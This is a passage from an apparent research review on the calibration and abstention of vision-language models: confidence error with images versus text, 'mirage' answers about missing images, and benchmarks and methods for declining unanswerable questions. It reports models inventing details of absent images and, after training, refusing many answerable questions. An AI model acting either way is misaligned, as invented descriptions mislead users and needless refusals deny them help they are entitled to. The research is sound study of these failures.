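| GPT-4.1 | 21.6 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.1 | 20.0 | 35.3 | 0.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 41.2 | 19.8 | 33.9 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 46.2 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 7.7 |
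| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 41.1 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 25.7 |

Nine of the ten models had a higher overall ECE with images than with text. The gap was often widest in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.8 points with formulas and 35.3 with plots.

The model's confidence may have been uninformative on formulas despite the low ECE. Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 60.3% of the mathematics problems shown as images, so if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 95%. The written versions were easy, so a similar confidence on every answer would have looked well calibrated. A low ECE on text therefore carries over to images only if the model is equally accurate on them or if its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

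OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini use the image itself in their reasoning steps, while o1 and the "Thinking" version of Kimi reason mainly in text. The overall ECE of o3 and o4-mini differed by only 4 to 5 points between images and text, compared with 16 for o1 and 18 for Kimi's Thinking version, and o3 was better calibrated with images. The ordinary version of Kimi had a similarly small gap but was poorly calibrated on both. However, o3's overall ECE of 3.7 points is lower than its ECE in three of the four subject areas, which suggests that overconfidence in some areas offset underconfidence in others.

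Xuan and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary image and video benchmarks. Accuracy alone can't explain o3's better calibration. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both answered about 50% of the questions correctly, but o3's ECE was 24.2 points and Qwen's was 46.6. The ECE of o4-mini, which also reasons over images, was 38.8 points, much closer to the 41.8 to 48.5 points of the models that don't. Because o3 and o4-mini were the only models tested that reason over images, and both are closed and from one company, it isn't possible to tell whether this reasoning or some other part of their training improved calibration.

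Reasoning in text had mixed effects. The Thinking version of Kimi was better calibrated than the ordinary version on MMMU-Pro (43.3 points versus 49.2) but worse calibrated on factual questions about images (47.6 versus 42.1).

In another test, the researchers printed the whole MMMU-Pro question inside the image. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, so they depend on the form of the question as well as the form of the evidence.

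Newer models can also respond differently to text and images with the same content. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on two IsoBench tasks. They gave each model one version of a problem, then both versions together. On the network problems, adding the second version changed a median of 34.4% of answers, although it contained no new information. The models had predicted almost no changes. These results concern changed answers, not calibration.

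### Asking about the image first

Xuan and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence on images with a two-stage prompt, which they call visual confidence-aware prompting. In the first message, they ask the model to describe the image in detail and rate its confidence in the description. In the second, they ask it to solve the problem and state a confidence that takes the first rating into account.

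On IsoBench images, this lowered ECE from 46.7 to 42.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.1 to 36.5 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.2% for the smaller model and from 53.7% to 57.0% for the larger one, where the gain in accuracy could account for about half of the improvement in ECE.

A simpler two-stage prompt, which asks for an answer and then a confidence, lowered ECE to 43.6 and 40.2 points. It worked better than the visual prompt on games for both models, and on algorithms for the smaller one. Having the model examine the image separately may help where it misreads the image, but the models remained severely overconfident with all these prompts.

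### Why text alone can be unfamiliar

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant without an image behaves like the language model it was built on. It compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with its underlying language model, Vicuna, on the same written multiple-choice questions about school and university subjects, and measures confidence from the probabilities of the answer options.

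Vicuna had an accuracy of 53.9% and an ECE of 20.1 points, compared with 39.8% and 42.0 points for LLaVA. The gap in ECE is larger than the gap in accuracy, so LLaVA may have been more confident than Vicuna despite making more mistakes. LLaVA also had the higher ECE under two other confidence measures, though by smaller margins.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on images had made text without an image unfamiliar to the model. The effect may be much weaker in newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 7.8 points on text, versus 3.4 for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B was instruction-tuned, so training on images may not account for the whole difference.

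A second experiment started with 4,500 questions about photographs. The researchers replaced each photograph with a detailed description written by LLaVA, then used Stable Diffusion to turn the description back into an image.

| LLaVA's input, besides the question | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3 | 8.8 |
| Description | 72.3 | 25.4 |
| Image generated from the description | 84.4 | 14.9 |

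The generated image can't contain facts about the original photograph that the description left out. Yet LLaVA did much better with the generated image, so missing information can't be the whole explanation for the poor results with descriptions. However, an image generator fills gaps with typical details, which often match the right answer. For example, a generated banana will usually be yellow, like most bananas in the photographs.

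The presence of an image seems mainly to make the answers more accurate, although Kim and colleagues take the result as evidence that it makes confidence more reliable. If all of the measured calibration error was overconfidence, LLaVA's average confidence was about 97% with the photograph, 98% with the description and 99% with the generated image. In that case, the model was almost certain under all three conditions, so its ECE rose and fell with its error rate.

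The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed the images from 2,017 science questions. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6%, and ECE rose from 30.5 to 37.7 points. By the same calculation, confidence stayed at about 85 to 86%.

### A learned substitute for the missing image

To improve answers to text alone, Kim and colleagues train a small add-on, the Latent Imagination Module (LIM), while LLaVA itself stays fixed:

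1. Start with one adjustable vector for each image vector that LLaVA expects.
2. Combine these vectors with information from the question through several cross-attention layers, which let one sequence draw on another.
3. Put the resulting vectors where the image would normally go.
4. Adjust the module to raise the probability of the right answer on 2,000 labelled text questions.

On the test questions from the same collections, LIM raised accuracy from 39.8% to 62.2% and lowered ECE from 42.0 to 3.7 points. A single temperature, fitted on 500 labelled questions, lowered ECE to 9.5 points without changing accuracy. This was about 85% of LIM's reduction in ECE, so most of the calibration error was general overconfidence that a single temperature can correct. LIM's main advantage over temperature scaling was its higher accuracy.

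The module also lowered average ECE from 38.4 to 12.5 points on eight other text tests that it had not been trained on. On the science questions without their images, it reached 56.8% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 points, better than LLaVA with the real images.

That last result makes it doubtful that LIM works by imagining the missing image. Nothing in its training compares its vectors with a real image, and an imagined picture shouldn't be more useful than the actual one. LIM may instead work like prompt learning, by adapting the model to multiple-choice questions. In the researchers' tests, blank images, random vectors and repeated spaces didn't reproduce its benefits, but none of these substitutes was trained. A better test would use trained vectors that don't depend on the question.

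### Answers about images that nobody supplied

When a question refers to an image that isn't there, the assistant should point this out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe the missing image instead, and calls such an answer a mirage. Its test, Phantom-0, contains 200 questions in 20 categories. Given the question "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image, Gemini 3 Pro replied with a specific number and identified the plate as Texan.

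The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates that averaged more than 60% across the categories. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models had rates of 90 to 100%.

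These rates come from the models' APIs, which companies use to build their own products. The models' public chat services detected missing images more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed the difference. An application that adds such a line automatically could therefore get a confident image description even when the upload failed.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from established benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on MMMU-Pro, microscopy questions (MicroVQA) and medical questions (MedXpertQA-MM). The accuracies without images are calculated from the number of correct answers they reported.

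| Model | MMMU-Pro, without → with images (%) | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 43.9 → 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 → 81.0 | 32.1 → 68.8 | 37.9 → 77.8 |

Across four models and six benchmarks, the researchers report that models without images kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20 to 25%. They also write that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. According to the counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the microscopy and medical questions, where images added 36.7 and 39.9 points.

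The wording of benchmark questions can reveal a lot about their answers. Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the average radiologist and the leading multimodal models, which are much larger.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes that an image exists. However, the prompt also asked the model to explain its guess, so the statement that the image was missing was not the only difference between the two conditions.

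### Questions that don't need the image, and a model as judge

Some benchmark questions can be answered from their text alone, so a model that answers correctly without an image hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. This matters for the benchmark results but hardly affects the mirage rate, because a question about the number on a particular licence plate can't be answered from its text.

Chance also inflates some of the benchmark results. To find questions that need the image, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without it. This left 23 to 26% of each benchmark. But if three models guess independently, at least one will be right 49% of the time with five options and 58% of the time with four. Many of the removed questions may therefore have needed the image.

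To score the mirage rate, the judge checked whether a response admitted that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty, not whether it described an invented image. A refusal on other grounds, or a general explanation that doesn't claim to see anything, could therefore count as a mirage.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked the same judging instructions, with a smaller judge model, against human labels for 420 responses. The judge found 96% of the mirages that people had identified, but only 48% of the responses it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. The test used blank and wrong images, and under these instructions an accurate description of a wrong image counts against the model. That mistake can't occur on Phantom-0, which has no images, so the judge was probably more accurate there. Even if half of the responses flagged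 on Phantom-0 were false alarms, a measured mirage rate of 60% would only fall to 30%.

The mirage rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it records whether a response expresses doubt, not how confident the model is. It would be better to ask the model for a numerical confidence with and without the image, and check whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

### Whether models know that the missing input matters

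Javadov and colleagues tested this knowledge without relying on a judge. They gave a model either the plot summary or the poster of a film and asked for its genres. The model also had to predict what it would answer if given both, and say whether the one it had was enough. The researchers then gave it both and compared the answers.

Restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases, but the models predicted a change in only 9.6%. When a model flagged its input as insufficient, the answer changed 77.6% of the time. These warnings covered only 13.9% of the answers that changed, so the absence of a warning is little evidence that an answer would stay the same.

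Any difference in the list of genres counted as a change. With a looser rule that accepted largely overlapping lists, the median was still 62.9%. A changed answer isn't always a better one, so these figures measure how well models predict their own behaviour, not how often they are wrong.

### Why training may allow a model to ignore the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. They compare the lowest loss a model can reach with the lowest loss it can reach while ignoring the image:

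$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much the image reduces it once the question is known. If the answers can mostly be guessed from the questions alone, this difference is small, and training puts little pressure on the model to use the image.

Suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training images are yellow and the rest are green. A model that always identifies the colour correctly can reach a cross-entropy loss of zero. A model that ignores the image and assigns "yellow" a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.20. If the two colours were equally common, the lowest loss a model could reach without using the image would be about 0.69.

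The model that ignores the image is also perfectly calibrated on these images, since it is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Its weakness appears only under distribution shift, for example if half of the bananas after deployment are green. Its confidence then stays at 95% while its accuracy falls to 50%. Good calibration on familiar images therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence comes from the image.

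Ahmed and colleagues tested how often questions can be answered from their text alone by giving five models 4,751 questions from ten domains without the images. At least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of them. On multiple-choice questions the share was 61.0%, below the 69.9% expected if all five models had guessed at random, partly because the models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The totals imply a share of about 17% for open-ended questions without a yes-or-no answer. Lucky guesses are less likely on these questions, so the 17% is better evidence that text alone can be enough.

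The benefit of the image also varied across the domains, from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy, so the argument is strong for some kinds of question but weak for others. It shows that the loss allows a model to ignore images on predictable questions, but not that training will produce such a model.

Ordinary training data contain no missing or unrelated images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer in those cases. The model may then answer as though it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies the question, even when the answer can't be predicted from the question's wording.

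### Signs of mirages inside the model

A model that answers questions about a missing image might also ignore an image it is given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal activations of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, and not mirage-like if it instead said that it needed the image. They paired rewordings of the same question that received different labels, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish mirage-like answers from the others.

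Across three benchmarks, the probes were right 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the wording of the responses was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time. The activations seem to contain some information that the wording doesn't, though the margin is modest.

Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. But the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which may explain part of this success.

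Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages occur either because the model answers from patterns in the text or because it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. The probes worked best on radiology questions, where the text gave the model little help with the answer, and the researchers think invented images are more common there. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

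Another weakness is that a model shown a yellow banana gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed "yellow" without the image, even when it used the image.

### Training models to decline

If confident answers persist because training never penalises them, training on examples with missing evidence should help. Ahmed and colleagues pair each training question separately with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image. The target is the normal answer for the proper image and a refusal for the others. An earlier stage trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

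The method, TIDE, lowered the mirage rate on blank and wrong images in all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models. The rates were 45 to 88% before training and 3 to 18% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate on blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%. Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest case, with a mirage rate of 24.4%.

A comparison of training sets supports the explanation that mirages come from a lack of invalid images in training. Further training on valid images alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 91.6%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the overall rate at 77.3%. The first training stage alone increased mirages, so the gain comes mainly from the examples of invalid images.

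The training also makes the model refuse some questions it should answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs of the same training. One run of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of only 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The trained Qwen model's refusal rate also rose from 29% to 63% as valid images became blurrier, although its training included no deliberately blurred images. Many of the assistants in the earlier tests of damaged images did not respond this way. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it still answers.

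## Declining to answer unanswerable and mismatched questions

An assistant may need to decline to answer even when it has received a sharp image, because the question may not match the image or a multiple-choice list may not contain the right answer.

### Five reasons to decline

Suppose a photograph shows a green car, the question is "What colour is the car?" and the options are green, red and blue. Each change in the table makes the question unanswerable.

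| Problem | Change to the example |
|---|---|
| The detail is not visible | A tarpaulin covers the car |
| The question assumes something absent | The question is "What colour is the lorry?" and there is no lorry |
| The image belongs to another question | The photograph shows a bowl of soup |
| The right option is missing | The options are red, blue and white |
| All the options are of the wrong kind | The options are Paris, Rome and Oslo |

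In the first three cases, the assistant lacks the evidence to answer. In the last two, the picture shows that the car is green, so the assistant should be confident of the colour and still reject every option. A CLIP classifier has the same problem when its label list lacks the right class.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

The simplest way to make an assistant decline is to discard every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and declining scores zero. If the confidence $p$ is calibrated, answering gains $p - k(1-p)$ points on average, so the assistant should answer only when

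$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If a mistake costs four times what a right answer gains, the threshold is 80%.

Declining to answer below a confidence threshold works for unanswerable questions only if the model is less confident on them. Suppose an assistant gets 80 answerable questions, which it answers with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 20 unanswerable ones, on which its confidence is 85%. With a threshold of 80%, it answers everything and makes 28 mistakes. A threshold of 88% would remove all 20 unanswerable questions and leave 8 mistakes in 80 answers, even though the model is miscalibrated. But finding that threshold requires labelled examples of unanswerable questions. If confidence were 90% on both groups, no threshold would separate them.

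Research on selective visual question answering studies this trade-off. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that models should abstain when uncertain. The natural measure is the risk-coverage curve. In the example above, raising the threshold from 80% to 88% lowers coverage from 100% to 80% and risk from 28% to 10%. In a recent example of this research, Seifi and colleagues tested open assistants with risk capped at 20%.

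*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), which covers research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, proposes using the perplexity of a reply to flag unanswerable questions. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the average token probability defined earlier, so a threshold on either measure can be converted to a threshold on the other.

Uncertainty rises more on unanswerable questions in some tests than in others. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) computed semantic entropy from ten answers per question and measured how well it separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On their own set of photographs, the AUROC was 0.69 for both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. For the smaller model, it was only 0.54 on TUBench, which covers code, geometry, tables and photographs, and 0.51 on UNK-VQA.

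UNK-VQA makes ordinary questions about photographs unanswerable by editing either the image or the question. Some edits mask an object in the image or copy it to another place. Others add details to the question that the image doesn't support, or remove details that the question needs. An AUROC of 0.51 means the model's answers varied about as much on the unanswerable questions as on the originals, so a threshold on semantic entropy would be almost useless for telling them apart.

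### MM-UPD and dual accuracy

Making a model decline more often is easy, but making it decline at the right times is harder. To test both abilities together, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD from the multiple-choice questions of MMBench. It has three tests:

- Absent answer detection removes the right option (820 questions).
- Incompatible answer set detection gives a question the options of another question (919 questions).
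- Incompatible visual question detection pairs a question with another question's image (356 questions).

The researchers first removed the 13% of MMBench questions that a reader could answer without the image. For the third test, they also left out questions that suit almost any picture, such as "How many dogs are there?", since the answer can be zero.

Every altered question has an answerable twin. Dual accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the original correctly and declines the altered version:

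$$\text{dual accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{original } i \text{ answered correctly}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{altered } i \text{ declined}].$$

The table shows what three models would score on 100 pairs.

| Behaviour | Originals answered correctly | Altered versions declined | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Always answers | 80 | 0 | 0% |
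| Declines selectively | 80 | 70 | 50–70% |

The model that always declines gets a perfect score on the unanswerable half and would average 50% over both halves without using the pictures. Its dual accuracy is zero because it never answers an original question. The selective model's dual accuracy depends on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs. If its 20 wrong answers and 30 failures to decline all fall in different pairs, it handles 50 pairs correctly. If every wrong answer falls in a pair where it also failed to decline, it handles 70 correctly.

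Miyai and colleagues ran each test in three ways: with no hint that declining was allowed, with an extra option such as "None of the above", and with an instruction to choose that option if no other was correct. The table lists dual accuracy for the three versions in that order.

| Model | Right option missing (%) | Wrong kind of options (%) | Mismatched image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6 / 38.8 / 37.1 | 7.0 / 46.1 / 52.1 | 0.0 / 39.3 / 31.7 |
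| CogVLM-17B | 0.5 / 39.3 / 3.8 | 0.5 / 18.3 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 19.4 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2 / 29.9 / 55.2 | 56.7 / 22.6 / 61.9 | 53.4 / 50.6 / 72.5 |
| GPT-4V | 49.0 / 50.5 / 56.1 | 61.2 / 65.6 / 60.7 | 62.4 / 61.5 / 57.9 |

The scores are mainly of historical interest because all four models are now old, but they show how differently models can respond to the same hint. The extra option helped LLaVA-1.5 but hurt LLaVA-NeXT-34B, perhaps because "None of the above" was never the right answer in LLaVA-NeXT-34B's training data. With the instruction, CogVLM chose "None of the above" for most of the answerable questions in the first two tests. It behaved almost like a model that always declines, and its dual accuracy was about 4%.

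A model that recognises one kind of unanswerable question may not recognise another. Miyai and colleagues tuned LLaVA-NeXT-34B on ordinary questions plus one of three kinds of altered question. Whichever kind they added, the model reached a dual accuracy above 72% on questions with unsuitable options. But when they added only questions with unsuitable options, it reached just 45.2% on questions with missing options and 26.7% on questions with mismatched images. A model can learn to reject absurd options without learning to compare plausible ones with the picture.

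### VisionTrap and the model that declined everything

Saadat and colleagues' dataset contains 1,500 questions about 300 images of surreal scenes, hybrids of animals and objects, and fictional characters. One question asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery working. When the questions came with four options, all were wrong, and the model could decline by answering "5". The table shows how often each model declined, as a range across the three kinds of image.

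| Model | With four options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4 | 95–98 |
| GPT-4o | 48–74 | 69–93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34 | 50–81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29 | 47–70 |

Without options, LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions overall, the best result of the four models. But when Saadat and colleagues gave the models 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions with the same kind of prompt, LLaVA declined 97.2% of them. Gemini declined about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones. A ranking based only on the unanswerable questions would put LLaVA first and Gemini last, even though Gemini could partly distinguish the two kinds of question and LLaVA could not.

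The prompt's wording may explain much of LLaVA's behaviour. Models must answer with "the option number" in both versions, but the only number in the version without options is the 5 that stands for declining, which LLaVA may have copied. The same flaw could have raised the other models' rates of declining, so the table is weak evidence that removing options makes models more cautious.

The scoring can also be too strict. Saadat and colleagues' examples of mistaken answers include replies that reject the question's premise, such as one stating that goldfish don't have dreams that anyone could decode. These count as failures because the model didn't also reply with a 5, although the explanation probably wouldn't mislead a user.

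### How a benchmark can give away which questions are unanswerable

Editing ordinary questions to make them unanswerable can leave traces. To look for these, He and Chen gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the question and its options alone, and trained a probe on the model's internal activations. Neither input is normally enough to show whether a question fits its image, so a probe that succeeds has probably found a shortcut.

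The clearest case was in TUBench, which blanks out cells to make questions about tables unanswerable. A probe that saw only the images identified the unanswerable questions with 99.67% accuracy on this subset of 400 questions and 60.88% on TUBench as a whole.

On MM-UPD, a probe given only the question and options was right 90.17% of the time overall and 99.84% of the time when the right option was missing. The altered versions have one option fewer than the originals, which probably let the probe identify them. He and Chen also count the probe's 98.10% on options of the wrong kind as a leak, but that is less clearly a flaw, because the text alone is enough to tell that "Paris" doesn't answer a question about colour. On UNK-VQA, neither probe did better than always guessing "unanswerable".

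The probes learned these shortcuts from thousands of labelled examples. An assistant without that training is unlikely to treat a list of three options as a sign that the answer is missing. Shortcuts are therefore a bigger problem for methods tuned on edited questions than for tests of an unmodified assistant.

### VAD-R

He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), from unedited photographs:

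1. A large Qwen model wrote questions about the photographs, some answerable and some not, with an explanation for each. After a first check, 30,386 remained.
2. A question-only probe tried to identify the unanswerable ones. The researchers kept the 8,357 questions on which it did worst.
3. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, compared the 4,066 unanswerable questions in this group with their photographs and accepted 926.
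4. The researchers added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852.

A person checked 100 of VAD-R's 300 test questions and found 93 correctly labelled. In about half of the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it. Only about a tenth concern something absent, so VAD-R mainly tests the first of the five listed cases.

He and Chen gave each model the photograph and question with no hint that it could decline. Separately, they asked it to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the photograph.

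| Model | Unanswerable, declined without a hint (%) | Unanswerable, judged so when asked (%) | Answerable, judged so when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7 | 49.7 | 76.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 74.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6 | 91.4 | 55.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6 | 81.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 86.0 |
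| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0 | 86.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |

Without a hint, every model declined fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, but most identified over 80% of them when asked directly. The photographs and questions were the same, so the prompt accounts for the difference. Vohra and Xu offered an option for insufficient detail in their test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined about half the time when the detail was lost. The two tests use different pictures, but offering a way to decline seems to help.

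The last column shows the drawback of direct questioning. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised nearly all of the unanswerable questions, partly because it also judged 62% of the answerable ones unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini classified 90% of each type correctly. The result for Qwen3.6-27B needs more caution because the benchmark's unanswerable questions include only those that this model had already judged unanswerable. Qwen3.6-27B also decided whether each model's reply counted as declining.

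Models declined unanswerable counting questions least often. Without a hint, none declined more than 13% of them, perhaps because any number looks like a reasonable reply. Qwen3.6-27B declined 71% of unanswerable questions about where things are.

### What the model represents and what it does

He and Chen then looked for a sign of answerability in the activations of the two Qwen2.5-VL models just before they begin to reply. For a given layer, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_U$ be the average activations for answerable and unanswerable training questions. A new question with activation $h$ gets the score

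$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\Bigl(h-\frac{\mu_A+\mu_U}{2}\Bigr)\cdot\frac{\mu_A-\mu_U}{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_U\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores on the training questions. A positive score places the question on the answerable side.

In the later layers, this score separated the two groups well. For the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.95 just before the model answered without a hint, yet the model declined only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions. The direction that separated the groups when the model judged answerability also separated them when it simply answered, with an AUROC of 0.94. He and Chen conclude that the model encodes answerability but doesn't act on it, and suspect this is because ordinary training mostly rewards answering.

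The paper's title calls this "knowing", which overstates the evidence. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the signal may be specific to VAD-R. He and Chen trained the 3-billion-parameter model to write its decision to answer or decline before each reply, a method they call Rep2Act. This raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3% on VAD-R, but only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. The AUROC of the decision signal was 0.93 on VAD-R and below 0.58 on the other two. If the model had a general representation of answerability, more of the improvement should have carried over to TUBench and UNK-VQA.

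### Strengthening the features linked to declining

Another way to use such signals is to change the activations while the model runs. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the list has 32,768 features per layer. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged:

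1. Collect 5,000 answerable questions about images and 20,000 unanswerable ones, each with "Unanswerable" among its options. The unanswerable ones include mismatched images, absent objects, false assumptions and missing answers.
2. Keep the unanswerable questions that the model declined and the answerable ones that it got right.
3. Find the three features that are most active when the model declines and the three that are most active when it answers.
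4. As the model reads a new prompt, strengthen the first three and weaken the others.

At the chosen layer, the last step changes each activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + g(x)\,\alpha\Bigl(\sum_{j \in \text{decline}} \bar{d}_j - \sum_{j \in \text{answer}} \bar{d}_j\Bigr),$$

where $\bar{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g(x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the activity of the declining features on the prompt $x$, so that most answerable questions receive only a weak push. The change adds about 1% to the running time.

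The table compares the method with two confidence thresholds and with prompting the model to decline when it lacks evidence. For UNK-VQA, the harmonic mean is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of answerable questions answered correctly and $b$ is the share of unanswerable questions declined. Like dual accuracy, it is zero for a model that always declines.

| Method, LLaVA-1.6-7B | UNK-VQA, answered correctly (%) | UNK-VQA, declined (%) | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD dual accuracy, missing option (%) | Wrong kind (%) | Mismatched image (%) |
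|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Prompt to decline | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Threshold on token probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| Threshold on P(true) | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised the share of unanswerable questions declined by 17 points and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 6. It had the best harmonic mean, but its lead over P(true) is small and their confidence intervals overlap. All the scores are low for a four-option test, where guessing gives 25% on both the answerable and unanswerable halves. The prompt did very badly here because it made the model decline nearly everything.

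Accuracy on the original questions fell much less on MM-UPD, by about one percentage point. Thresholds still did better when the right option was missing or the options were of the wrong kind. Averaged over the three tests, dual accuracy was 44.4% for Dr. No and 48.1% for the threshold on token probability. Adding the prompt to Dr. No gave the highest average, 49.2%, but this combination answered only 4% of UNK-VQA's answerable questions correctly.

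Hasanov and colleagues suggest that their method struggles when the correct option is missing because the image still points to a clear answer, so nothing about the image and question looks wrong. But the probability of the chosen letter tends to fall, since none of the remaining options fits well. A confidence threshold can therefore help identify this kind of unanswerable question.

Dr. No's advantage on mismatched images did not hold for a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, where it scored 50.7%, below the token-probability threshold (54.5%) and P(true) (55.1%). On that model it led slightly on options of the wrong kind. Features chosen at random gave LLaVA almost no improvement on either benchmark, so the choice of features matters, but which questions they help with differs between models.

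Hasanov and colleagues also applied the method to text-only questions with Qwen3.5-2B. They found new features using a set of mathematical problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether features found with images carry over to text. Averaged over three sets of mathematical problems, the share of unanswerable problems that the model declined rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. The average harmonic mean of the two was 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best threshold.

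On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the harmonic mean fell from 61.1 to 59.9. The method reads the features for declining to answer at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it may miss a gap in the evidence that appears only when the model tries to connect the passages.

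## Training and correcting assistants so that their confidence follows what they see

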